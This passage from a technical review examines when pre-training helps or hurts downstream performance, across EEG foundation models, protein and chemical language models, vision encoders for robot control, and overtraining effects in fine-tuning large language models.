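Where pre-training did help, classical descriptors supplied most of the same information. These include the power spectrum (the strength of each frequency at each electrode) and measures of how the signals at different electrodes vary together. The last column of the table shows the results when both classifiers were also given these descriptors. The average gain over the five families fell from 0.070 to 0.002. On sleep staging, a random-weight encoder with descriptors scored 0.564, compared with 0.431 for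 the pre-trained encoders alone.

REVE was an exception, keeping a gain of 0.066 on ERPs, as was LEAD, an encoder for detecting Alzheimer's disease, which kept 0.058 on clinical tasks. The descriptors don't capture everything the tasks need, since decoding ERPs from them was near chance while EEGNetv4 reached 0.26.

### Scrambling the recordings

The overlap with the descriptors suggests that the encoders learn mostly about spectra. To test this, Maye-Lasserre and colleagues altered the pre-training data so that spectra survived and most other structure did not. The procedure has three steps:

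1. Take a four-second window and write each electrode's signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Each wave has a size and a phase, which is its position in its cycle when the window starts.
2. For each frequency, draw a random angle and shift the phase of that wave by the same angle at every electrode.
3. Add the waves back together.

If the complex number X(c, k) holds the size and phase of wave k at electrode c, and φ(k) is the random angle, the second step is:

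new X(c, k) = X(c, k) · e^(iφ(k))

The cross-spectrum, X(c, k) multiplied by the complex conjugate of X(d, k), describes how electrodes c and d relate at one frequency. The conjugate turns the second factor e^(iφ(k)) into e^(−iφ(k)), so the two phase shifts cancel and the cross-spectrum doesn't change. The power spectrum doesn't change either, because it is the cross-spectrum of an electrode with itself.

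The scrambling destroys the alignment between frequencies. A sharp spike forms where many waves peak at the same moment, and random shifts scatter those peaks across the window. The new signal has the same spectra but different waveforms, and events no longer happen at their original times.

They used the scrambled signals in two experiments. In one, they pre-trained REVE-small, a transformer with 12.7 million weights, from scratch on a large hospital archive. They hid 75% of the one-second pieces of signal and trained the network to reconstruct them. The visible and hidden pieces came from the same scrambled window, with new random angles each time. They then froze the network and tested it on real recordings. In the other, they trained EEGNetv4 from scratch on scrambled, labelled recordings from each downstream task and tested it on scrambled recordings.

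| Downstream dataset | REVE-small pre-trained on real signals | REVE-small pre-trained on scrambled signals | EEGNetv4 on real signals | EEGNetv4 on scrambled signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor imagery (BCI IV-2a) | 0.111 | 0.134 | 0.440 | 0.168 |
| Motor imagery (PhysioNet) | 0.124 | 0.115 | 0.395 | 0.075 |
| ERPs | −0.013 | −0.005 | 0.341 | 0.000 |
| Flickering lights | 0.724 | 0.721 | 0.894 | 0.882 |
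| Sleep staging | 0.541 | 0.541 | 0.537 | 0.554 |
| Clinical (abnormality) | 0.593 | 0.587 | 0.532 | 0.561 |

Averaged over the six datasets, the network pre-trained on scrambled signals scored 0.349, the one pre-trained on real signals scored 0.347, and the one with random weights scored 0.146. The 95% interval for the difference between the two pre-trained networks runs from −0.008 to +0.012, so scrambling had no measurable effect on average. The same scrambling reduced EEGNetv4 to chance on ERP decoding and removed most of its score on motor imagery, but made little difference on the other three datasets.

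Both pre-trained networks scored about zero in the ERP row, so their agreement reflects a shared failure and is not evidence of how ERP information transfers.

Harsher scrambling did damage transfer. Drawing separate random angles for each electrode, which keeps the power spectra but breaks the relations between electrodes, lowered the average to 0.283. Noise that matched only the covariance between electrodes gave 0.262. The network pre-trained on the covariance-matched noise reconstructed real signals far better than the one pre-trained on the spectrum-matched noise, explaining 57% of the signal's energy against 5%, but it transferred slightly worse. How well a network does the pre-training task is therefore a poor guide to how well it transfers, even among networks of identical design.

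Real and scrambled pre-training also gave similar results when the network predicted internal representations of the hidden pieces instead of the signal itself, with an encoder of 69 million weights, and with five times as much pre-training. Two other architectures, CBraMod and LUNA, transferred about equally well after either kind of pre-training. On the abnormality task, however, scrambled pre-training scored about 0.02 lower than real pre-training in two of the variations.

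### Why scrambling supports a causal claim

A correlation between task type and the size of the gain would leave many explanations open. Motor-imagery and ERP datasets differ from sleep and clinical ones in the people recorded, the equipment, the number of classes and the strength of the relevant signal. The hospital archive may also resemble the clinical datasets more closely. Any of these could produce the uneven gains in the first table.

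Scrambling removes waveforms and timing from the pre-training data while keeping the source recordings, architecture, settings and training budget fixed. It didn't reduce transfer, so the benefit of pre-training doesn't depend on that structure. Removing the same structure from the labelled data destroyed supervised ERP decoding, so the downstream task does need it.

A network pre-trained on real recordings may still learn something about timing in a form that the classifier can't use. The experiment also doesn't show that the objective is at fault, because the architecture might be unable to represent timing, or the hospital recordings might contain too few useful examples of it.

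### Adding labels, then taking them away

To separate these possibilities, Maye-Lasserre and colleagues pre-trained REVE-small directly on each task's own recordings. They started two networks from the same random weights and gave them the same windows. One minimised only the reconstruction error. The other minimised:

reconstruction error + 0.02 × label error

The label error measures how badly a linear classifier predicts the task's labels from the encoder's features. After 4.1 million windows, counting repeats, they copied the network trained with labels. One copy kept both terms and the other continued with reconstruction alone. Both trained on another 8.2 million windows, in the same order and with the same pieces hidden. At each checkpoint they froze the encoder, trained a new classifier and tested it on people whose data the encoder had never seen.

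| Network | Motor imagery | ERPs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only, after 4.1 million windows | 0.074 | 0.005 |
| Reconstruction and labels, after 4.1 million windows | 0.367 | 0.277 |
| Labels kept to the end | 0.291 | 0.260 |
| Labels removed, reconstruction to the end | 0.146 | 0.013 |
| Reconstruction only, at the end | 0.065 | −0.003 |

The same architecture, trained on the same recordings, could learn both tasks once the objective included labels, so neither the architecture nor the recordings can explain why training on reconstruction alone failed. Learning the tasks raised the reconstruction error only slightly, by at most 0.74%.

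Training on reconstruction alone then removed most of the gain from the labels. ERP decoding dropped from 0.277 to 0.094 within the first half million windows. Every checkpoint got a new classifier, so an outdated one can't explain the drop. Part of the decline on motor imagery has another cause, since that score also fell in the copy of the network still trained with labels. Each dataset has only about 24,000 training windows, so by the end the network had trained on each window roughly 500 times.

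To estimate why reconstruction does so little to teach the network these tasks, the researchers also measured how much the error of the best possible linear reconstructor fell when it was given the correct label. They expressed this reduction as the size of an artificial pattern, planted in the signal, that would reduce the error equally. The label was equivalent to a pattern of 0.15 standard deviations in sleep recordings and 0.11 in clinical ones, but only 0.03 in motor imagery and 0.015 for ERPs. Knowing that an ERP occurred hardly helps to fill in a missing stretch of signal, though a nonlinear reconstructor might benefit more.

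More or better-matched data didn't make up for this. Increasing the hospital recordings from 222 hours to as many as 23,164 improved no family by more than 0.012. Pre-training on a motor-imagery dataset helped motor imagery less than pre-training on the hospital archive did. ERP decoding stayed at chance even with 7.5 times as many unlabelled ERP windows, all cut around the stimulus.

The case against reconstruction as a pre-training task is strong for motor imagery and ERPs. But another objective that doesn't use labels might work better, and the experiments only tested models with up to 69 million weights.

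### From no benefit to actual harm

Objective mismatch explains no gain more easily than it explains a loss. If pre-training teaches nothing relevant, a frozen network should do about as well as its random-weight copy. A loss requires pre-training to remove something useful that the random copy had. The experiment with the labels shows that reconstruction can remove useful features a network has already learned, but a random network has no learned features to lose.

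Random features can still carry useful information, though, because they pass on a mixture of everything in the input. There is a hint of this in the ERP results. With a classifier that kept separate features for each electrode, two random copies of REVE-small scored 0.081 and 0.099, while the networks pre-trained on real signals averaged 0.037. But one run with five times as much pre-training scored 0.130, so the disadvantage from pre-training doesn't look stable.

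### Proteins and molecules

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and protein language models learn to predict hidden amino acids in a chain. In *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, Li, Amini and colleagues (2024) ran 370 experiments on two families of these models, transformers and convolutional networks. They trained linear models on the features from every layer and compared them with three baselines: a plain encoding of the sequence, a copy of the model with random weights, and a copy with the pre-trained weights shuffled.

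They counted an objective as aligned with a task only if pre-training beat the references and better pre-training kept improving the result. Only three of the ten downstream tests qualified, all of them on secondary structure, the local folding of the chain. On these tests, features from deeper layers, larger models and later checkpoints all helped. A plausible reason is that amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, so a model that predicts hidden amino acids has to learn something about structure.

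On five other tests, including melting temperature and where in the cell a protein ends up, pre-training beat the references, but the benefit stopped growing early. The largest improvements came in the first three to five layers, even in models with more than 30. The scores levelled off below those of the best model for each task, so there was still room to improve. On the last two tests, where a model trained on proteins with few mutations must predict the effect of more, pre-training did not improve on the random weights or the plain encoding.

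Li and colleagues' evidence for mismatch is weaker than the evidence from EEG because they observed how scores varied with depth and training without removing any structure from the pre-training data. They also chose the cut-off for alignment themselves, and fine-tuning might have changed the results. In one of their controls, larger models improved on two tasks by about as much with random weights as with pre-trained ones, so an improvement with size in other studies doesn't by itself show that the pre-training objective teaches what the downstream task needs.

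Chemical language models read molecules written as strings of symbols. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) pre-trained one with 4.87 million weights for four passes through 42.4 billion symbols and tested 17 checkpoints on 36 tasks. The pre-training error fell throughout, but downstream performance peaked before the end of the first pass. Fine-tuned scores levelled off early, and probe scores tended to get worse. On 26 of the 36 tasks, lower pre-training error went with worse probe scores.

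Sagawa and Kojima also measured the pre-training error on the downstream molecules, and it kept falling too. The model got better at filling in the symbols of those molecules while its features became less useful for predicting their properties. Unfamiliar molecules therefore can't explain the decline, which suggests that the objective is the cause. Larger models did tend to transfer better. Sagawa and Kojima call this negative transfer, but they measure the decline relative to earlier checkpoints.

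### Two cases from images

The harm can also come from a supervised stage between pre-training and the downstream task. In *Diminishing Returns in Self-Supervised Learning*, Bridge, Sun and colleagues (2025) pre-trained a vision transformer with 4.8 million weights to reconstruct hidden parts of photographs. The downstream task was segmentation, labeling every pixel of a pet photograph as animal, background or uncertain. In some runs, they added an intermediate stage that trained the network to sort about 14,000 photographs into six types of scene. The table shows results for pre-training on 200,000 images, scored by mean intersection-over-union, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, out of 100.

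| Labelled pet photographs | Scratch | Pre-trained | Pre-trained, then scene classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 43.7 | 57.1 | 49.9 |
| 1,000 | 53.3 | 62.4 | 57.3 |
| 4,000 | 63.0 | 67.6 | 65.0 |
| 6,000 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 67.5 |

The extra classification stage lowered the score in all 18 combinations of pre-training and downstream data tested. With 250 labelled photographs, it removed more than half of the gain over training from scratch. But 17 of the 18 scores were still above the from-scratch baseline, and the other was only 0.3 points below it, so the stage did not produce clear negative transfer.

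Bridge and colleagues attribute the negative transfer to the geometry of the objective, since scene classification needs one answer for the whole image, whereas segmentation needs an answer at every point. To test this, they replaced the classification stage with training on targets for each patch of the image. A probe then predicted the segmentation classes from the patches with 93.3% accuracy, compared with 76.1% after scene classification and 79.5% after pre-training alone. However, the patch targets are close to what the probe predicts, and the paper gives no segmentation scores for this version. The classification stage also ran for 200 passes at eight times the pre-training learning rate, which could have overwritten features regardless of its objective.

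The pre-training data, as well as the objective, can be a poor match for the downstream task. Liu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Customized Self-Supervised Pre-training with Scalable Dynamic Routing*, split ImageNet into one half that was mostly objects and another that was mostly plants and animals. They pre-trained on each half and on the full set with the same self-supervised method, which matches two altered copies of an image. The full set gave the best result on only five of 11 downstream datasets. The objects half was best on aircraft, cars and scenes, beating the full set by 7.83% on scenes, and the organisms half was best on flowers, pets and food. All three networks made the same number of passes through their data, so the halves gave these better results with fewer training steps.

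The comparison includes no baseline trained from scratch. Its results also differ from those for EEG, where changing the source of the recordings had little effect on which tasks benefited from pre-training. The content of the data may matter more when the objective already suits the task.

### Same objective, same task, different architecture

Objective mismatch is a relation between a pre-training objective and a downstream task, so by itself it predicts the same outcome for every architecture. Some results in the EEG benchmark don't fit that prediction, such as these on one flickering-light dataset.

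| Encoder | Random weights | Pre-trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOT | 0.866 | 0.645 | −0.220 |
| REVE | 0.583 | 0.816 | +0.233 |
| CBraMod | 0.063 | 0.674 | +0.611 |

Pre-training clearly hurt BIOT, with a 95% interval from −0.280 to −0.165 for the change in its score. A randomly initialized copy of BIOT scored almost as high as the fully supervised EEGNetv4 (0.894), so pre-training had little room to raise the score and a lot of room to lower it. CBraMod and LUNA both learn by reconstructing hidden signal, but pre-training raised CBraMod's average on sleep staging by 0.271 and lowered LUNA's by 0.082. Their developers used different data and training recipes, so neither comparison isolates the effect of architecture.

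In chemistry, pre-training helped one graph network, GIN, and hurt another, GAT, even though the objectives, molecules and downstream tasks were the same. A mismatch between objective and task should have held back both, so mismatch alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

The idea could still hold if architectures learn different things from the same objective, since two networks can reach a similar error by relying on different properties of the input. Researchers could test this with the scrambling method by removing one property of the molecules at a time, pre-training both GIN and GAT on what remains, and checking whether each removal affects the two networks differently. None of these studies has tried this.

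## Why do pre-trained image encoders help some robot-learning methods and not others?

The graph experiments kept the learning method fixed and changed the architecture. In robot control, researchers can do the opposite by attaching the same pre-trained image encoder to policies that learn in different ways and seeing which ones benefit. The encoder turns each camera image into features, and the policy, a smaller network, uses these features to choose the robot's next movement.

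In imitation learning, the robot learns from demonstrations. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to output the action an expert took in the same situation. In reinforcement learning, the robot, usually called an agent, tries actions, receives rewards, and learns to collect as much reward as possible. Model-free reinforcement learning adjusts the policy directly from this experience, often using a critic, a network that predicts future reward. Model-based reinforcement learning also trains a world model, which predicts how the situation will change and what reward will follow. The agent uses those predictions to plan or to practise.

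### A stronger baseline for imitation

Early results favoured pre-trained encoders. In *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) trained policies using frozen encoders that had been trained only on standard image collections. These policies could match or beat policies given the simulator's true state instead of images.

In *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found that much of the reported advantage of frozen pre-trained encoders over training from scratch came from a weak baseline. For behaviour cloning, they kept the earlier set-up, including its small convolutional network, and changed only the training images, shifting each one slightly at random. On a task in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen, this raised the success rate of the network trained from scratch from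 22.0% to 74.8%, compared with 81.3% for the best of three frozen encoders. On a second task with the same hand, the network trained from scratch rose from 16.9% to 51.4%, above the best frozen encoder's 47.5%. Frozen encoders were slightly ahead with only 10 demonstrations, but training from scratch was generally better with 100.

Hansen and colleagues then fine-tuned the three encoders on the demonstrations. PVR and R3M are convolutional networks (ResNet-50), and MVP is a vision transformer. The table shows average success rates, in per cent, on the simulated-hand tasks.

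| Encoder | Frozen | Trained on the task, no shifts | Trained on the task, random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVR | 52.9 | 50.5 | 65.0 |
| R3M | 64.0 | 55.5 | 80.5 |
| MVP | 44.0 | 18.7 | 31.1 |
| Small network from scratch | | 19.4 | 63.1 |

With random shifts, fine-tuned R3M clearly outperformed the network trained from scratch. Hansen and colleagues think the frozen encoders' performance suffers because they were trained on real photographs and videos, while most of the tests use simulated scenes. MVP got worse with fine-tuning, which they attribute to the difficulty of training transformers.

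These comparisons don't strictly measure the gain from pre-training because, as is common in robot learning, the scratch network is much smaller than the encoders and has a different design. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a matched comparison on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm. They trained a small vision transformer together with the policy, starting from either random weights or those of DINOv2, which was trained without labels on 142 million images. Success was 78.1% with random weights and 97.0% with DINOv2 weights. With the DINOv2 weights frozen, it was only 77.2%, so pre-training helped only with fine-tuning.

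In the same experiment, pre-training may have helped one encoder and hurt another. A ResNet-34 of similar size, pre-trained on ImageNet labels, reached 74.5%. Chen, Yang and colleagues report that DINOv2 beat the next-best encoder by 14.9 points, so the runner-up scored about 82.1%. The runner-up should be the ResNet-34 with random weights, since the other two of the four combinations of architecture and initialization scored lower. If so, pre-training raised the transformer's score by 19 points and lowered the convolutional network's by about 8. However, the two were pre-trained differently, and each policy was trained with a single seed.

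### Agents that learn a world model

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put pre-trained encoders into two model-based agents. DreamerV3 trains its policy on sequences that its world model generates, and TD-MPC2 uses its model to search for good actions. They replaced the part of each agent that processes images with a frozen encoder and one trainable linear layer. The encoders included DINOv2, two versions of CLIP, R3M, and VC-1, which was trained to reconstruct hidden parts of 5.6 million images.

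The ten simulated tasks ranged from swinging up a pole to stacking cubes and collecting objects in a room. Colours, sizes, objects or positions varied between training episodes. For most tasks, Schneider and colleagues kept 20% of these variations out of training and tested the agents on them.

Agents that learned their encoder from scratch usually learned at least as fast as those with pre-trained encoders. They also did better on average across tasks in the unfamiliar scenes. VC-1 was the only pre-trained encoder that performed well across the main groups of tasks.

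A mismatch between photographs and simulated scenes can't fully explain this. Schneider and colleagues also pre-trained encoders to reconstruct images from the tasks themselves, and agents using them still did worse than agents trained from scratch. But the agents trained from scratch used their own convolutional encoders and smaller images. The results show that frozen encoders were a poor choice for these agents, but not that pre-training made any particular architecture worse.

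*LeWAM* (2026) reports similar results from planning with a learned world model on four simulated tasks. An encoder trained with the rest of the system averaged 91.5% success, compared with 82.7% for frozen DINOv2 features. The gap was 20 percentage points on Push-T, which involves pushing a block into position, and less than one point on a task with a cube, where both were near 100%.

### Is the problem predicting rewards?

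A world model can mispredict future states or rewards. To find out which errors mattered, Schneider and colleagues trained agents to swing up a pendulum and ran their world models on 200 recorded sequences. Across encoders, an agent's average benchmark score correlated only weakly with its error in predicting future states (−0.22, p = 0.4), a correlation that could easily be chance. The score correlated more strongly with the error in predicting rewards (−0.66, p = 0.004).

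They also drew two-dimensional maps of the agents' internal states. With encoders learned from scratch, states with similar rewards lay close together, while with pre-trained encoders they were more mixed with other states. This may be because most image pre-training doesn't use rewards, so nothing forces the encoder to keep the details that determine them. An encoder trained inside the agent, by contrast, learns partly from errors in predicting rewards.

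The correlation doesn't establish that reward errors cause poor performance. One encoder, pre-trained to divide images into regions, led to low reward errors but not to good performance. The errors were also measured on a single task, while the scores came from many. Poor performance could instead cause the reward errors, because each agent learned from experience it had collected itself. An agent that rarely swung the pendulum up would have seen few high rewards and had little chance to learn to predict them.

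### When the scene changes in a new way

Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, agree with Schneider and colleagues more than the papers' titles suggest. They also used DreamerV3, with CLIP or DINOv2 as the encoder, and found that pre-training did not speed up learning. When tested on picking up unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar positions on a table, the agent trained from scratch did better than those with pre-trained encoders, as in the earlier study.

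The result changed when Jones and colleagues replaced the light wooden table, which had stayed the same throughout training, with a darker one. They used a score that is 0 for random actions and 1 for the best possible result. The scratch agent's score fell by 106%, so it did worse than an agent acting at random. The score of an agent with a partly fine-tuned DINOv2, in which only the last quarter of the layers trained, fell by 28%.

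Driving experiments gave a similar result. The agents trained in clear, sunny weather, and the tests added rain, fog and darkness. The agent trained from scratch lost 79% of its score in the milder conditions and 87% in the worst ones, while an agent with frozen DINOv2 lost 6% and 33%. Agents with fully fine-tuned encoders did well in the milder conditions, but their scores collapsed in the worst ones. These encoders had also lost most of their ability to classify ImageNet photographs, a sign that fine-tuning had overwritten what they learned in pre-training.

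The most likely reason for the disagreement is what varied during training. In Schneider and colleagues' experiments, colours often changed from episode to episode, so an encoder trained from scratch could learn to ignore them. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the table always looked the same during training, so an encoder trained from scratch had no examples from which to learn that the table's appearance was irrelevant. Pre-training on varied photographs can teach an encoder to tolerate such changes. Jones and colleagues found that the agent trained from scratch represented images of the old and new tables very differently, while the frozen encoders' representations overlapped. They also allowed fine-tuning and gave the agent DINOv2's features for each patch of the image, whereas Schneider and colleagues used a single vector for the whole image.

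In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) tested the same frozen encoder in both kinds of reinforcement learning. They trained agents to find an object in a simulated house, then changed the surfaces, lighting, sky, objects and clutter but kept the layout. PPO is a model-free method. The table gives success rates averaged over five houses and five seeds.

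| Learning method | Encoder | Training house | Changed house |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | From scratch | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| PPO | Frozen MAE | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| PPO | Frozen I-JEPA | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| PPO | Frozen DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| TD-MPC2 | From scratch | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| TD-MPC2 | Frozen DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

DINOv2 made no difference in the training house, but in the changed house it added 0.37 to PPO's success rate and 0.26 to TD-MPC2's. So learning a world model doesn't prevent an agent from benefiting from a frozen encoder. The choice of encoder matters, since MAE gave PPO no advantage. The TD-MPC2 comparison isn't matched, because the scratch version also took in three frames at a time and used a different image resolution.

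Srivastava and colleagues list three differences that might explain why Schneider and colleagues found no such benefit: visual features varied during training, the simulated scenes looked less like ordinary indoor images, and the frozen features entered the agent through a single linear layer. The last explanation looks least likely, because Schneider and colleagues tried several nonlinear layers with VC-1 in DreamerV3 and found almost no difference.

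Training on images with randomly altered colours can also make an agent robust, without pre-training. Hansen and colleagues tested cloned policies in scenes with random colours. A network trained from scratch this way reached 53.1% of the maximum score, while the best frozen encoder reached 37.2%. In the simulated houses, though, altering the colours only raised PPO's success from 0.29 to 0.34, which is within the variation between seeds.

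Imitation learning shows the same contrast between familiar and changed scenes. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) reports on a policy that predicts future scenes as well as actions. Starting the policy's encoder from V-JEPA 2.1, a model pre-trained on video, barely changed its success rate on LIBERO, from 96.70% to 96.85%, but raised it from 36.90% to 46.55% on LIBERO-Plus, a harder version with altered conditions. Success on LIBERO was already near its maximum, so that test could hardly have shown a benefit.

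### Different methods use different features

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control*, compared 14 frozen encoders on 21 robot tasks. They tested behaviour cloning, model-free reinforcement learning, and a method that rewards the agent when the encoder's features for its camera images are similar to those for an expert's. R3M was the best encoder for cloning but the second worst for these visual rewards. An encoder pre-trained as a masked autoencoder scored close to zero with visual rewards, because its features didn't track progress through a task.

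The two imitation methods depend on different properties of the features. On the kitchen tasks, cloning worked better when a linear probe could read object and joint positions from the features, while visual rewards worked better when similar photographs had similar features. The rankings under reinforcement learning were unreliable. When Hu, Wang and colleagues repeated one set of experiments with six new seeds, R3M's success rate changed by about 25 points. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) reanalyses the same 14 encoders and finds that a measure of encoder quality predicts success well for cloning and visual rewards, which rely directly on the frozen features, but less well for reinforcement learning from task rewards.

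Pre-trained encoders can also affect methods within the same category of learning differently. *The Imitator Game* (2026) compares two ways of generating actions in imitation learning, ACT and Diffusion Policy. Switching to the VideoMAE encoder lowered ACT's success rate by 0.09 but lowered Diffusion Policy's by 0.53, from 0.67 to 0.14.

The task matters as well. Williams and Polydoros (2024), in *Pretrained Visual Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, compared encoders on two tasks using the same model-free method. A small convolutional network trained from scratch was best at pushing a small puck, while frozen DINOv2 was best at opening a drawer. They suggest that pre-trained encoders do better with large, distinct objects. The puck could fit inside a single patch of a vision transformer's input. Several runs with frozen transformers never learned to push the puck, and many neurons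 in those runs stayed nearly inactive throughout training.

*Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hung, Dong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the error signal that reaches the encoder may also matter. The study compared starting weights for an encoder that kept training during reinforcement learning. With EXPO, a model-free method, encoders pre-trained by imitation or with DINOv2 did about as well as random weights or worse. With PPO, both did better than random weights on average. The table gives PPO's success rates in per cent on three robot-arm tasks, averaged over three seeds.

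| Starting weights | Fitting a nut on a peg | Moving a can | Lifting a cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.2 | 95.4 | 99.6 | 86.4 |
| DINOv2 | 81.3 | 92.1 | 98.3 | 90.6 |
| Imitation | 86.7 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 94.0 |
| Value pre-training | 93.8 | 97.1 | 99.6 | 96.8 |

The random and imitation encoders have the same architecture, so that comparison is matched. The size of the gain is uncertain because almost all of it comes from the nut task, where the random-weight average has a standard error of 16.5 points.

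Hung and colleagues suggest that pre-training may affect the two methods differently because of which errors update the encoder. In PPO, errors from both the policy and the critic do, so features that help predict an expert's actions are directly useful. In EXPO, only the critic's errors do, and the critic has to predict how different actions would change future reward. Training an encoder to imitate an expert doesn't require it to represent actions the expert didn't take. This explanation remains untested because PPO and EXPO differ in many other ways. Letting the policy's errors update the encoder in EXPO would test it directly.

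Their own pre-training method, the last row of the table, trains the encoder to predict future reward and to rank good actions above others. It also raised EXPO's average success on the same three tasks from 90.6% to 97.8%. This fits Schneider and colleagues' suspicion that ordinary image pre-training leaves out information about rewards. But when Hung and colleagues transferred the encoder without the critic's first layer, success was 91%, no better than with random weights. The method also learns from successful demonstrations of the downstream task, so its advantage over DINOv2 may come partly from training on scenes from that task.

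## Does it happen in large language models?

Robot researchers can usually train a baseline from scratch, even if its design differs from the pre-trained encoder's. Large language models rarely have such a baseline. They learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, over trillions of tokens of text, while the downstream task may offer only tens of thousands of example conversations. A network trained from random weights on those conversations alone would barely learn to write sentences, so the gain from pre-training would be enormous but uninformative.

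Researchers therefore ask whether the last part of pre-training helped. They compare a model that had more pre-training with one that had less, or a model that went through an extra stage with the same model without it. Because the baseline is also pre-trained, a worse result means that the additional training did harm, but not that random weights would have been a better start.

### More pre-training, worse fine-tuning

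Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, studied OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pre-training. Before fine-tuning, the later checkpoints did better on every benchmark. They then fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. The checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens then scored up to 3% lower than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, and 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. On these tests, it performed at the level of a checkpoint pre-trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

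Whether more pre-training hurts depends on the task measured. Among checkpoints fine-tuned to answer questions about images, those with more pre-training scored higher on that task but lower on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

Their explanation is that long pre-training makes the weights fragile. To test it, they trained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with more pre-training. Early in pre-training, a model improves faster than its sensitivity to noise grows, so the noisy model gets better too. Later, the sensitivity grows faster than the model improves, and the noisy model gets worse.

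Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. Tuning the rate for each model sometimes helped. Even with tuned rates, the longest pre-training gave worse results on the fine-tuning task for two of six downstream datasets, and worse predictions of general web text for four.

A linear network shows how this can happen. Suppose it multiplies two weight matrices of size d × d and learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the error. If noise of variance γ² then hits every weight, the new feature also gives the noise something to disturb, which adds at least 2dγ²σ. The net change in error is at least:

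σ(2dγ² − σ)

With d = 100 and γ² = 0.001, a feature reduces the error overall only if its strength is above 0.2. A feature of strength 0.5 removes 0.25 from the error and adds 0.10. A feature of strength 0.1 removes 0.01 and adds 0.02, so the network's error would be lower without it. Long pre-training adds mostly weak features like the second one.

### Tokens or learning rate?

The OLMo checkpoints all come from one training run, during which the learning rate fell. Springer and colleagues point out that later checkpoints therefore differ from earlier ones in learning rate as well as in the number of tokens they were trained on.

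Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling learning rate causes much of the damage. Their argument rests on sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upwards around the current weights. Suppose the loss along one direction is a parabola with curvature h. A step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. If h exceeds 2/η, that factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last and training leaves the region. A constant learning rate thus keeps the network out of regions sharper than 2/η, and lowering the rate tenfold raises that limit tenfold.

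The measurements fit this account. The learning rate for SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B stayed constant for most of pre-training and fell only towards the end. Sharpness stayed flat until the learning rate fell, then climbed. In SmolLM3, the amount of general ability lost in fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and comes mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion weights.

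They estimate sharpness by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions change, which is nearly the same test that Springer and colleagues used. The two groups agree that late checkpoints are fragile but disagree about the cause. The falling learning rate probably isn't the only cause. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero for every one of their small models, and those trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. But a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the effect of the learning rate from the effect of more training.

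In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of 1 and 8 billion weights, either holding the learning rate constant after a short warm-up or lowering it in one of several standard ways. They searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model. The table shows the average benchmark score with a constant pre-training rate minus the best score from any falling schedule.

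| Model and pre-training | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens plus 500 billion of curated text | −0.3 | +1.4 |

In every row, the constant learning rate gave a worse model before fine-tuning and a better one afterwards. The differences are small, but the test is strict because it compares the constant rate with the best falling schedule for each measure. The models trained with falling rates were two to three times as sharp. Across the seven schedules for the 1B model, sharpness and fine-tuned score had a correlation of −0.71, but seven schedules are too few to rule out chance. The experiment shows that a choice that improves pre-training can hurt the fine-tuned model. It doesn't show that training on more tokens has this effect, because the number of tokens was fixed.

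Nobody has yet shown overtraining in a large model under ordinary conditions. Springer and colleagues didn't find it in OLMo's 7B models with up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because that is only about 430 tokens per weight. OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,500 tokens per weight. *EvoLM* (2025) reports that the benefit of more pre-training levelled off by 320 billion tokens in models of 0.5 to 4 billion weights, but its highest ratio was 640 tokens per weight, also far below 2,500.

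*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) provides some separate evidence of fragility. It compares fine-tuning runs that differ only by a small disturbance and finds that longer pre-training can raise the barrier between the solutions they reach.

### Specialist text

Engineers often continue pre-training on raw text from one field, using the same next-token objective, before fine-tuning.

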